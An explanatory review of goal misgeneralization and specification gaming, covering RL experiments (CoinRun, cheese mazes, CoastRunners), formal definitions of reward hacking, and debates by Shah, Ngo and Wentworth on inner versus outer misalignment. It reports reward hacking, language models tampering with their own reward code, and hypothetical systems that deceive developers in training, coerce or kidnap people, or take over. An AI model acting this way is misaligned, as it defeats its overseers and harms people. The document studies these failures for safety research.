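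The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and the levels it trains on. Most stayed competent and preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in 2022, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how computers store color, as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one and get the same reward. Agents that relied on the red channel would tend to choose the yellow gem over a green line, while agents that relied on the green channel would tend to choose the line. On a black background, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. Their preference between these two lines accounted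 for 56% of the variance in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

So the apparent general preference for color over shape was largely an accident of encoding. But encoding doesn't fully explain the results. Agents that learned to reach a red line on black had only one useful channel, yet they still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

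They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and looked for unusual ones. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, although it had the same reward and training procedure as the other 511. A developer who trains a single large system cannot tell from its training score whether it is typical.

### Underspecification as a matter of degree

In the usual account of goal misgeneralization, different goals fit the training feedback equally well. This is true of CoinRun with a fixed coin, but in three of the other experiments the training data weakly favored the intended goal.

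Monster Gridworld is the clearest case. Shah and colleagues note that even the 25-step episodes contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. The agents ate some apples and received points for them, but never received points for shields. They trained for at least three billion steps, until their performance stopped improving, and still learned to value shields too much. More of the same data would probably not have helped.

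In Keys and Chests, an agent that only gathered keys would have earned nothing, so the reward clearly favored opening chests over gathering keys alone. But the agent actually gathered keys and visited chests from time to time, which only delayed its reward somewhat. Langosco and colleagues discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so opening a chest 50 steps late reduced its value by about 5%.

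They also varied the cheese maze by placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, which they enlarged from size 1 to 16. Once the region is larger than one square, an agent that just walks to the corner will sometimes miss the cheese. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese in fully random mazes, but they continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. An agent could also head for the region and then look for the cheese inside it, which would lose no reward in training. The training data therefore weakly favored "cheese" over "corner", but not over this combination of the two.

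A similar thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. In each example, the computer first asks for the unknown values. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model tended to output "What's 6?" before answering. According to the prompt, the computer gives the answer when it knows the values of all the variables, so the instructions favored the intended behavior and only the examples were ambiguous.

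The advantage of the intended policy f\* over the policy f that pursues the proxy goal is the gap in their training scores, s(f\*) − s(f). If a share α of the training situations are distinguishing situations, f loses an average of c points in each, and the two policies score the same everywhere else, the gap is αc. In CoinRun, the gap is zero when the coin is fixed. With 2% of the coins moved, an agent that missed every moved coin would lose an average of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points per level, out of a possible 10.

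Underspecification is therefore a matter of degree, and whether the gap is large enough for training to choose f\* over f depends on the algorithm. An algorithm that always found the highest-scoring policy would choose f\* for any gap above zero, but real training stops at a policy that is good enough. If the agent learns the proxy goal despite such a gap, the failure is partly one of optimization, because training did not find an available policy with a higher score.

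Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how large α has to be. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended one. A level is distinguishing, to degree C, if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the intended goal. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing.

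They trained agents in three small grid environments, setting α to 0, 1 and values between 0.00001 and 0.1. The standard method drew levels at random from a fixed distribution. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, agents misgeneralized until α reached about 10%. The threshold was similar in a version of Keys and Chests that had 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, an α of 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization. Much longer training lowered this threshold slightly.

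Langosco and colleagues had not tried any share between zero and 2%. The threshold depends on the task, and 2% would have been too little in two of these three environments, although their result is sometimes taken as a sign that a little variety fixes the problem.

### Minimax regret

If distinguishing levels are too rare, one remedy is to have the training process look for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with *minimax expected regret*. Ordinary training maximizes the average score over a fixed distribution of levels, whereas this method looks for the policy π that minimizes

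max_Λ G(π; Λ)

where Λ is any distribution over the available levels and G is the expected regret, or shortfall from the best possible score. In effect, an adversary chooses the levels on which the policy does worst, and the policy then trains on those.

If the red ball is on the right in one training table out of a thousand, the robot with the color camera loses only 0.001 of its average reward by going by position. But the adversary can choose that kind of table every time, which raises the robot's regret to 1. If the robot goes by color, its regret is 0 whatever the adversary chooses.

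The proof of the method's advantage uses the same reasoning. If the policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of 0 has at most ε regret on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that approximate minimax regret prevents goal misgeneralization under any shift within the given space of levels. The guarantee applies to an ideal training method.

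The practical methods store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on those more often. In the corner maze, all of them prevented goal misgeneralization when α was 1%, whereas standard training needed about 10%. The strongest version also made small edits to stored levels and calculated the true best score for each one. It was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to one level in 100,000.

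The best score is normally unknown, however, and the methods then estimate it from the agent's best result so far on that level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high score by chance, so the estimates of its regret were unreliable. With these estimates, the version that edits levels did worse than standard training.

These methods also fail if α is zero, unless their edits can create distinguishing levels. The reward must be correct in those levels too, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge is an assumption. The methods cannot help a robot with a greyscale camera. Whichever side the robot favors, the adversary can put the red ball on the other, so the robot's worst-case regret never falls below one half.

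### The effect of earlier training

All the agents described so far learned one task from scratch. Large AI systems usually go through several stages of training with different objectives, so their later behavior may also depend on what they learned to pursue earlier. Brown and Young tested this in May 2026 with 298 agents and 190 training sequences of one or two stages. In each stage, the agent gained one point for reaching an object of a fixed color and shape in an eight-by-eight maze and lost 0.1 for every other step. The reward was again correct in that only the target object earned the point.

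They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were fairly consistent. When they fitted a single score per object to three quarters of an agent's choices, the scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs where there was a clear preference. The training reward did not require this consistency.

Agents often kept goals from the first stage after the second. An agent that had learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross was still attracted to blue objects and to diamonds. If the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned to value the new feature less strongly. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more and crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

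Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the target's value to a fixed level and then stops. In a simplified version, every feature starts at 0, the values of the target's features rise at the same rate, and the fixed level is 1. Training on a red diamond gives red ½ and diamond ½. A red cross is then worth ½ because it is red, so training on it adds only another ½, which red and cross share equally. Red ends at ¾ and cross at ¼. Without the earlier training on the red diamond, cross would have reached ½.

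The full model allows some features to be learned faster than others and to affect one another. It correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in about 88% of clear cases, or 79% when Brown and Young measured only the relative preference between the two objects, ignoring how often the agent reached neither. On the first measure, a version that used only the latest stage scored 77%, while one that ignored the order of the stages scored 87%, so for most predictions what an agent had trained on mattered more than the order of the stages.

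Brown and Young's finding that shape usually outweighs color is the opposite of the 2022 result. The objects in the original maze were often only a few pixels wide, so their shapes were hard to recognize. But most of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained also chose the yellow gem over the red line, even though both shapes were clearly visible. The networks and color schemes also differed, so neither set of results supports a general rule about color and shape. Brown and Young used only one random seed per agent, although the 2023 study had found that changing the seed could reverse an agent's preference. They argue that having many similar training sequences partly makes up for using a single seed.

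### How often does this happen?

These experiments show that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal, but they give little evidence of how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues admit that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The researchers typically chose a feature that had been constant in training and changed it in the test. Nobody counted how many other features they could have changed without any effect. The large studies of 2023 and 2026 report how many agents behaved in each way, but only in mazes built to make the goal ambiguous.

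The sphere-visiting agent is closer to an unplanned case because its developers had not built it to fail, but the anti-expert was still a deliberate test. Shah and colleagues suggest the language model InstructGPT as another candidate, but are unsure whether its training reward was correct. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents that choose between a web search and a programming tool. In training, a text cue accompanied factual questions, which usually called for a search. When the researchers added the cue to a mathematics problem that required running code, the agent searched the web instead. This setting is more realistic, but the researchers had again arranged the correlation.

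The measured thresholds do not apply to real systems either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues could set α because they knew the proxy goal in advance and could tell which levels were distinguishing. Developers of a system in use would first have to guess the proxy goal. Shah and colleagues propose a more direct estimate, in which testers vary the features that stayed fixed in training and record what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization.

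## How does specification gaming differ from goal misgeneralization?

In specification gaming, unwanted behavior earns reward, whereas the CoinRun agent lost reward when it ran past the coin. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, which comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners.

### A boat that goes in circles

Most people would say that the aim of CoastRunners is to finish the boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would correspond to finishing the race. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into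 other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course normally.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the points for targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, a reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best, but potential-based ones don't. In the simplest form of potential-based shaping, the agent gains points for moving to a more promising position and loses the same number for moving back. The targets in CoastRunners gave the boat points on every lap of the lagoon. With this form of shaping, a lap would have added nothing overall, because the boat ends up where it started.

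The agent did all this in the game it had trained on, so the failure doesn't require a distribution shift. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behavior to the task specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm, which succeeded in finding a high score.

### Scoring the behavior on the original reward

The simplest way to tell the two failures apart is to check how the unwanted behavior scores on the original reward function. A high score points to a misspecified reward, and a low score points to goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues give this test in a footnote, and it matches Ngo's rule.

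A score is "high" or "low" relative to some baseline, and a natural baseline is the score that the intended behavior would get in the same situation. For version A of the two-ball example, suppose that each touch earns one point and the robot has time for 20 taps. For version B, suppose that lifting the red ball earns one point.

| Failure | Score of the unwanted behavior | Score of the intended behavior | Diagnosis |
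|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners: circling in the lagoon | 20% above human players | Lower than for circling | Misspecified reward |
| CoinRun: running past the moved coin | 0 | 10 | Goal misgeneralization |
| Version A: tapping a ball | 20 | 1 | Misspecified reward |
| Version B: lifting the blue ball | 0 | 1 | Goal misgeneralization |

The diagnosis affects what the designers should do next. Suppose they add some tables with the red ball on the right and use an algorithm that is better at finding high-scoring policies. In version B, these changes favor the intended behavior, which now scores higher than choosing by position, whereas in version A they produce a robot that taps faster.

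The test gives only one diagnosis, but a system can have both problems, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out. Suppose a robot earns a point for every touch and has trained only with the red ball on the left. It might learn to tap whichever ball is on the left. After someone swaps the balls, it taps the blue one and still scores 20, so the test detects the bad reward but misses the robot's reliance on position. That reliance might become visible only after the designers correct the reward and retrain the robot on the same tables.

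*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) gives a real example of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization occurring together. Language models trained in environments that rewarded minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function. The early training rewarded the wrong thing, and the models then extended what they had learned to a new kind of situation.

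### Hackable rewards

The test compares the unwanted policy with the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar comparison to define a property of the reward. It distinguishes the proxy reward, which the designers use in training, from the true reward, which captures what they want. The proxy reward may be flawed, whereas an agent can learn a proxy goal even when the training reward is correct.

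Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement under the first reward and makes things worse under the second.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward gives one point per clean room, but the training reward gives one point for a clean attic and nothing for the other rooms.

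| Policy | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

A robot that switches from the first policy to the second gains a point of training reward and leaves the house dirtier. If the training reward also gave a point for the bedroom, no change in which rooms the robot cleans would raise the reward and leave the house dirtier, so leaving the kitchen out of the reward would be safe.

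The improved training reward and the true reward become hackable if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 point of training reward and 1 of true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times out of ten, earns 0.9 and 1.9 on average. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the training reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the set of policies includes all random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same score.

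By this standard, almost any imperfect reward is hackable, so calling a reward hackable does not mean that a particular agent has exploited it. Skalse and colleagues chose a strict definition because nobody can predict which policies a training run will pass through. They acknowledge that the definition is conservative and that a hackable reward might be safe under limited optimization.

An unhackable reward doesn't prevent goal misgeneralization. If the training reward equals the true reward, the two inequalities can never both hold, so the reward is unhackable. The robot in version B had such a reward and still lifted the wrong ball.

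### Three kinds of misspecified reward

If specification gaming means finding high scores, more capable agents should be better at it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and sorted them into three kinds.

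A reward has the wrong weights ("misweighting") if it measures the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. For example, a traffic reward might put too little weight on acceleration, which increases carbon emissions, relative to commuting time. A reward uses the wrong concept (an "ontological" error) if it replaces what the designers care about with something else, such as average speed instead of commuting time. The third kind of error is too narrow a scope. For example, if a city monitors speeds only on its highways, a traffic system can push congestion onto local streets. CoastRunners rewards hitting targets instead of finishing a race, and version A rewards touching a ball instead of lifting it, so both look like ontological errors.

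Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on each of nine rewards. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. With five of the rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with the wrong concept, and the only one with too narrow a scope. These numbers are too small to show which kind is most dangerous.

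In four of the five cases the drop was sudden, which the paper calls a phase transition. In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway from a ramp, and the reward was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp, so the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because people were stuck on the ramp. The smaller networks' results gave little warning of this.

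Network size is only one measure of capability. A Riverraid reward that put too little weight on smooth movement caused no misalignment as networks grew, but longer training on it eventually reduced the true reward. Another rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without firing.

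The insulin task shows that a reward is misspecified only relative to someone's goal. Pan and colleagues trained agents to minimize health risk, but took the true goal to be that of a patient who wants the lowest total cost of insulin and emergency visits. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. In a similar simulation, a later paper, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), makes health the true reward and uses a training reward that puts saving money on insulin first. Spending more on insulin to reduce risk, which Pan and colleagues count as a failure, is roughly the intended behavior in the later paper.

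Experiments with language models have found mixed effects of capability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold similar to those in the traffic tasks: in one environment, only models above a certain size visibly hacked the reward. These models also showed measurable signs of reasoning about the evaluator. *SpecBench* (2026), however, found that stronger coding agents had a smaller gap between their scores on tests they could optimize for and on held-out tests, although even the strongest still had a gap. Some of the weaker agents' gap may come from a lack of skill, since an agent that cannot build a whole working program may still pass the tests it can see.

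### Rewards that work until an agent optimizes them

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the flawed reward and the true reward across episodes. In most cases it was clearly positive, even when the agent was hacking the reward, which suggests that these results weren't simply due to rewards that were bad from the start. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for agents early in training.

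Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this observation. They argue that designers choose a reward because it tracks what the designers want over some familiar range of behavior, such as ordinary human driving. They represent that range by a base policy, and require the training reward to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the training reward gets less true reward than the base policy.

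This solves two problems with the stricter definition. It excludes rewards that nobody would have thought reasonable, such as the true reward with a minus sign in front, and it sets a threshold for failure. The threshold is easier to apply when designers already have a sensible policy to compare with. Laidlaw and colleagues report the following true rewards, where less negative is better:

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
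|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the flawed reward | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, but kept close to the base policy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The agents in the third row maximized

J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

where R̃ is the flawed reward, μ_π is the distribution of situations and actions that the policy produces, and χ² measures how far this distribution is from that of the base policy. In theory, λ should be proportional to √(1 − r²), so a reward that tracks the true one less closely calls for a larger penalty. The figures come from the best of several values of λ, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward would have trouble picking out.

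The method works because human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. The agent moved into situations that were very rare under the base policy, and in those situations speed and commuting time were no longer correlated. Specification gaming can therefore involve a kind of distribution shift too. But here the agent caused the shift during training, and the reward function scored and reinforced the new behavior, whereas in CoinRun the shift came only after training.

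Researchers still use both definitions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the correlation-based definition, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to prove that a corrected reward is no longer hackable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is closer to Skalse and colleagues' definition, since it counts a reward as misspecified whenever the reward fails to preserve the true order of preference.

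### Lava

A flawed reward can also produce good behavior throughout training and fail only after a distribution shift, as in goal misgeneralization. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward function covers only these two goals, and the robot behaves well on her training map, which contains only dirt, grass and the target. The robot later encounters lava. Alice would want it to go around, but she never thought of lava and gave it no penalty, so the robot drives straight through.

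Langosco and colleagues cite this paper when they concede that misspecification can produce failures similar to goal misgeneralization. Their test still gives a result. Suppose reaching the target earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. On the new map, the direct route takes 6 steps and crosses lava, while the route around it takes 10. The last column shows the scores if Alice had remembered to deduct 100 points for lava.

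| Route | Alice's reward | Reward with a lava penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the lava | 4 | −96 |
| Around the lava | 0 | 0 |

The unwanted route scores higher on Alice's reward, so the reward was misspecified. In the paper's experiments, the robot plans its route directly from the reward function, so it has had no chance to learn a different goal.

The designers of a second hypothetical robot did include the penalty. Through trial and error on the same map without lava, where it never loses those 100 points, this robot learns a policy of taking the shortest route. On the new map it also drives through the lava, but it scores −96 when it could have scored 0, so its failure is goal misgeneralization. Both robots could have taken the same routes and received the same rewards throughout training. The diagnoses differ only because the second robot's reward function includes the penalty,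 which it never incurred in training.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a remedy that makes the resemblance even closer. They treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, and interpret it in light of the map she had in mind. If w̃ stands for the weights she gave to each type of terrain, M̃ for the training map and w for the weights she really wants, then

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) · P(w)

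The middle term is large if the behavior that w̃ produces on the training map would also score well under w. That map has no lava, so any weight for lava fits equally well, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. It then chooses a route that does well even under the worst of the plausible weights, and so avoids the lava. It would also avoid a new terrain that Alice would have liked, such as a giant pot of gold. In effect, the method treats Alice's reward as underspecified, since many reward functions fit the training map equally well.

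To apply the test to lava, we have to know how the original reward function scores it. This is easy if Alice's formula has an explicit weight for lava, even a weight of zero. In a more realistic variant of the experiment, her reward depends on a classifier trained to recognize only dirt, grass and the target. A cell is worth 1 point if the classifier labels it as the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The classifier has to give lava one of these labels, and which one it gives is arbitrary. Suppose a robot with a learned policy crosses one cell of lava when it could have crossed one cell of dirt. If the classifier labels the lava as the target, the crossing scores higher than the dirt would have, and the test points to a misspecified reward. If it labels the lava as grass, the same crossing scores lower, and the test points to goal misgeneralization.

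## Who decides what the reward says about situations absent from training?

The lava classifier returns a definite label for any terrain, but when people give the reward by judging a system's work, the reward may be undefined for situations they never judged. In early 2023, Rohin Shah argued that this often makes it unclear whether a failure is outer or inner misalignment, the older names for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization.

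### The pull-request case

Shah's example is a hypothetical AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. People describe the feature they want, and programmers merge the system's pull request if they judge it useful. The system receives a reward for each merge. Throughout training, the programmers judge correctly. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

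In a second version of the story, the system noticed that it was in training. It wrote useful pull requests to make the programmers think it was helpful, and was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah showed both versions to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. A majority called the first an outer failure, and almost all called the second an inner one. But the second version only adds information to the first, so anyone who is sure the second is an inner failure should call the first either inner or ambiguous. The group was small, and people changed their minds quickly after discussing it, so the quiz is mainly evidence about first impressions. Shah guessed that people say "outer" when a story describes the training process and "inner" when it describes the system's reasoning, although most failures involve both.

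In 2022, Shah and colleagues described a similar scenario in which the system steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click "merge". They called it goal misgeneralization because, until then, the best way to get people to click had been to write useful code. Shah's later analysis shows that this label depends on how one chooses to classify failures.

| Basis of classification | Diagnosis of the first version | Further choice |
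|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Either one | What the reward would have been in situations absent from training |
| Quality of the training feedback | Goal misgeneralization, or unclear if reasons count | What makes feedback good |
| Root cause | Unclear | Which of several causes was the main one |

Classifying by objectives means comparing the ideal, design and revealed objectives, and the design objective is the difficult one to identify. In the pull request example, it could be a programmer's judgment of how well the code implements the feature, or the probability that a programmer merges it. These two measures gave the same results throughout training. But a forced merge of useless code scores badly on the first, which makes the failure goal misgeneralization, and well on the second, which makes it reward misspecification. CoinRun avoids this problem because its reward is a short program,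 and everyone agrees on what it would return if the coin were moved.

The second scheme classifies failures by the feedback the system actually received. A failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system still generalized badly. This distinction helps developers choose a remedy. They can improve the feedback process to address an outer failure, and vary the training situations or change the system's inductive biases to address an inner one.

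It still requires a standard for good feedback. Suppose feedback is good if it rewards good outputs and not bad ones. Then both versions of the story are goal misgeneralization, because the programmers approved only useful pull requests. Now suppose good feedback must also reward outputs only when the system produced them for good reasons. Then the second version is an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded code that the system wrote to deceive them. The first is ambiguous, because we aren't told why the system wrote the code. Under this standard, the added detail about deception favors a diagnosis of "outer", although it had moved most of the researchers towards "inner".

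The scheme also needs some hypothetical rewards, though fewer than the first scheme. Judging whether feedback was good may require knowing what reward the programmers would have given for a different action in the same training situation, such as leaving out a requested feature to avoid a security hole. And if the programmers made a few mistakes, someone has to decide how many are enough to count the failure as an outer one.

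Classifying failures by root cause is meant for cases where incorrect rewards and inductive biases both contribute. It involves deciding which was mainly responsible, but Shah doubts that most failures have a single root cause.

### Rewards that nobody gave

A commenter objected to Shah's account of the first scheme, arguing that we often do know what the reward would have been, because we can run the reward function on the new situation or ask the people who rated the system. The commenter thought the real problem was that this reward had no influence on the trained system, so it makes little sense to use it to classify the system's failure. Shah accepted this as another good reason to be skeptical of the scheme.

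To illustrate the objection, suppose we add a second team to version B of the two-ball example. This team uses the same training tables, but its formula rewards lifting the left ball instead of the red one. The two formulas agree on the reward for every action on every training table. If both robots also start with the same parameters and go through the same random choices, they end up identical, and both lift the blue ball when someone swaps the positions. The first team's formula gives that lift 0 and the second team's gives it 1, so a test based on the original reward diagnoses goal misgeneralization in the first robot and a misspecified reward in the second.

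Langosco and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, meaning that the observed behavior is optimal under two reward functions that would reward different behavior in other situations. They apply the idea to an agent's goal, but the example shows that it also applies to the designers' reward, because nobody could tell from the training record which formula a team had used.

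We can use the hypothetical reward to predict what more training would do, although the commenter is right about how the robots came to fail. If both teams add tables with the red ball on the right, the first robot will lose reward for lifting the blue ball and can learn to go by color. The second robot will earn full reward for the same mistake, so its team also has to correct the formula. Correcting the formula without adding tables would change nothing, because the old tables would produce the same rewards as before. Shah made this point about feedback that is wrong only on inputs the system never saw.

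The same applies to the pull-request system. Its developers could add simulated situations in which coercion is possible. If independent reviewers decide the reward, coercion will lower the system's reward, but if a script gives reward whenever someone clicks "merge", the system will learn to coerce. The original story doesn't specify which arrangement the developers had, and it made no difference during training, but they can settle the question by choosing one.

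Another hypothetical system is rewarded for answering questions correctly, and it eventually kidnaps people so that they will ask it easy ones. The reward seems correct if the system's job is only to answer questions, and we would then expect the training process to keep it within that job. But a reward that ignores kidnapping looks incomplete for a system that can act throughout the world. One proposed solution is to decide in advance what the reward should cover and what the rest of training should handle.

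Shah concluded that people should stop trying to sort every failure into either specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. CoastRunners is clearly the former and CoinRun the latter, but many other failures do not fit cleanly into either category. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) also notes that the two can be difficult to distinguish in specific cases. Shah thinks the distinction is more useful for planning. Developers can choose a standard for good feedback and build a process that meets it, then search for new situations where the system would still act badly.

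### How much would the rewards have to change?

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo had already acknowledged a limit to the rule of scoring bad behavior with the original reward. The rule works if the new environment is fairly similar to the training environment, as when a Go program trained against an AI plays a person, or if the reward is very general, such as human evaluation. After a large shift, such as from simulation to the real world, even the people who gave the reward may find many reasonable ways to extend it.

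Ngo's second framing instead classifies failures by their causes. The system does no further training in the new environment, so its behavior there depends on the rewards it received earlier and on how it generalizes from them. Ngo suggests measuring how much the developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. Techniques that trace a system's output back to particular training examples might provide an estimate. The failure is clearly an outer one if a few examples with easily corrected rewards had a large effect, and clearly an inner one if a strong inductive bias would have produced the misbehavior under almost any rewards.

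Ngo's measure handles mixed cases better than a yes-or-no test. Suppose the programmers had wrongly merged five pull requests out of ten thousand, and correcting those five would have prevented the coercion. The reward would then be mainly responsible, although 99.95% of the feedback was correct. However, Ngo only outlines the measure, and computing it would require estimating how a system would have turned out after a different training run.

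Version B can be diagnosed without an estimate. "Lift the red ball" and "lift the left ball" lead to the same lift on every training table, so any reward that depends only on the robot's behavior must score the two policies equally. No change to the rewards on those tables can favor color over position, so the failure is as purely inner as possible by Ngo's measure. The same diagnosis applies to the second team's robot because it received the same rewards.

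This could change with better technology. Ngo mentions speculative proposals for rewards that depend on a network's internal activity as well as its actions. If designers could detect whether the robot was using color, they could reward it for doing so, even on the old tables. Version B would then count as an outer failure, because different rewards could have prevented it. Ngo considers it an advantage that the boundary between inner and outer failures can move, since turning an inner failure into a more legible outer one is a step towards fixing it.

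Ngo prefers a third framing, which applies the same measure to goals inside the system. In this framing, a goal is an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with how valuable the system estimates those outcomes to be. A robot that reaches for whatever is on the left, without even implicitly estimating the value of outcomes, therefore has no goal and is neither aligned nor misaligned. One would have to examine a robot's network to find out whether it has a goal in this sense.

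The last framing covers systems that keep learning after deployment. If a little feedback would quickly change the system's goals, the rewards its developers choose during deployment are mainly responsible for a bad outcome. If the goals resist many corrections, earlier rewards or inductive biases are responsible. Ngo sees no need for a sharp boundary between 10, 1,000 and 100,000 updates, but offers one based on Paul Christiano's work, which is whether better feedback could have changed the goals quickly enough to prevent a catastrophe. The robot in version B could make many wrong lifts while it learned, whereas the pull-request system might take control of its own training before feedback could change its goals.

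### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had proposed a very different boundary in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). The argument starts from the policy that training would find if it worked perfectly:

π* = argmax_π E[Σ_t r_t | π]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, the sum is the total reward over time, and E is the average over the training distribution. π* is the policy with the highest average total reward. Wentworth calls the objective outer aligned if π* does what we want.

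Suppose training returns a policy π that behaves badly. If π is optimal by this formula, then an optimal policy is misaligned, so the objective was wrong. If π is not optimal, training failed to find a better-scoring policy. So if the objective is outer aligned, any misalignment must come from imperfect optimization. Therefore, whenever training optimizes fully, a failure to generalize from training to deployment is an outer failure. By this reasoning, birth control is an outer failure of evolution, because it was not available in the ancestral environment.

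In version B, "left" and "red" both earn 1 on every training table, so both are optimal. One of these optimal policies fails on the new table, so version B is an outer failure by Wentworth's definition, even though the reward formula rewards exactly what the designers want. The formula for π* includes the training tables as well as the reward, and the designers got the tables wrong.

If the red ball had been on the right in even one of a hundred training tables, "left" would not have been optimal, and we would blame the same failure on the search algorithm instead of the objective.

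The argument also covers a system that deceives its developers in training and acts against them later. If that system gets the highest possible training score, the objective is wrong. Wentworth allows one exception, in which the system's internal optimization can exploit weaknesses in the training algorithm so that the system survives with less than the best score. Some genes similarly bias which genes a parent passes on, so they spread even when they harm the organism.

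### The replies from Ngo and Hubinger

Ngo objected that no training environment is identical to the real world, so almost every problem that first appears in deployment would count as an outer failure. In one commenter's extreme example, designers attach a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input. That alone is an outer failure on Wentworth's definition, because the objective has become "be aligned during training".

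Ngo instead proposed scoring the behavior with the training reward function, or with a natural generalization of it. Wentworth replied that if the function would not reward the behavior highly, training must have failed to optimize. Version B is a counterexample, because the reward for lifting the blue ball on the new table is 0 even though the training algorithm had already found a policy with a perfect score on the tables it was given. One can still blame the training procedure as a whole for using those tables, as Wentworth also did, but a better search for high-scoring policies would not have helped.

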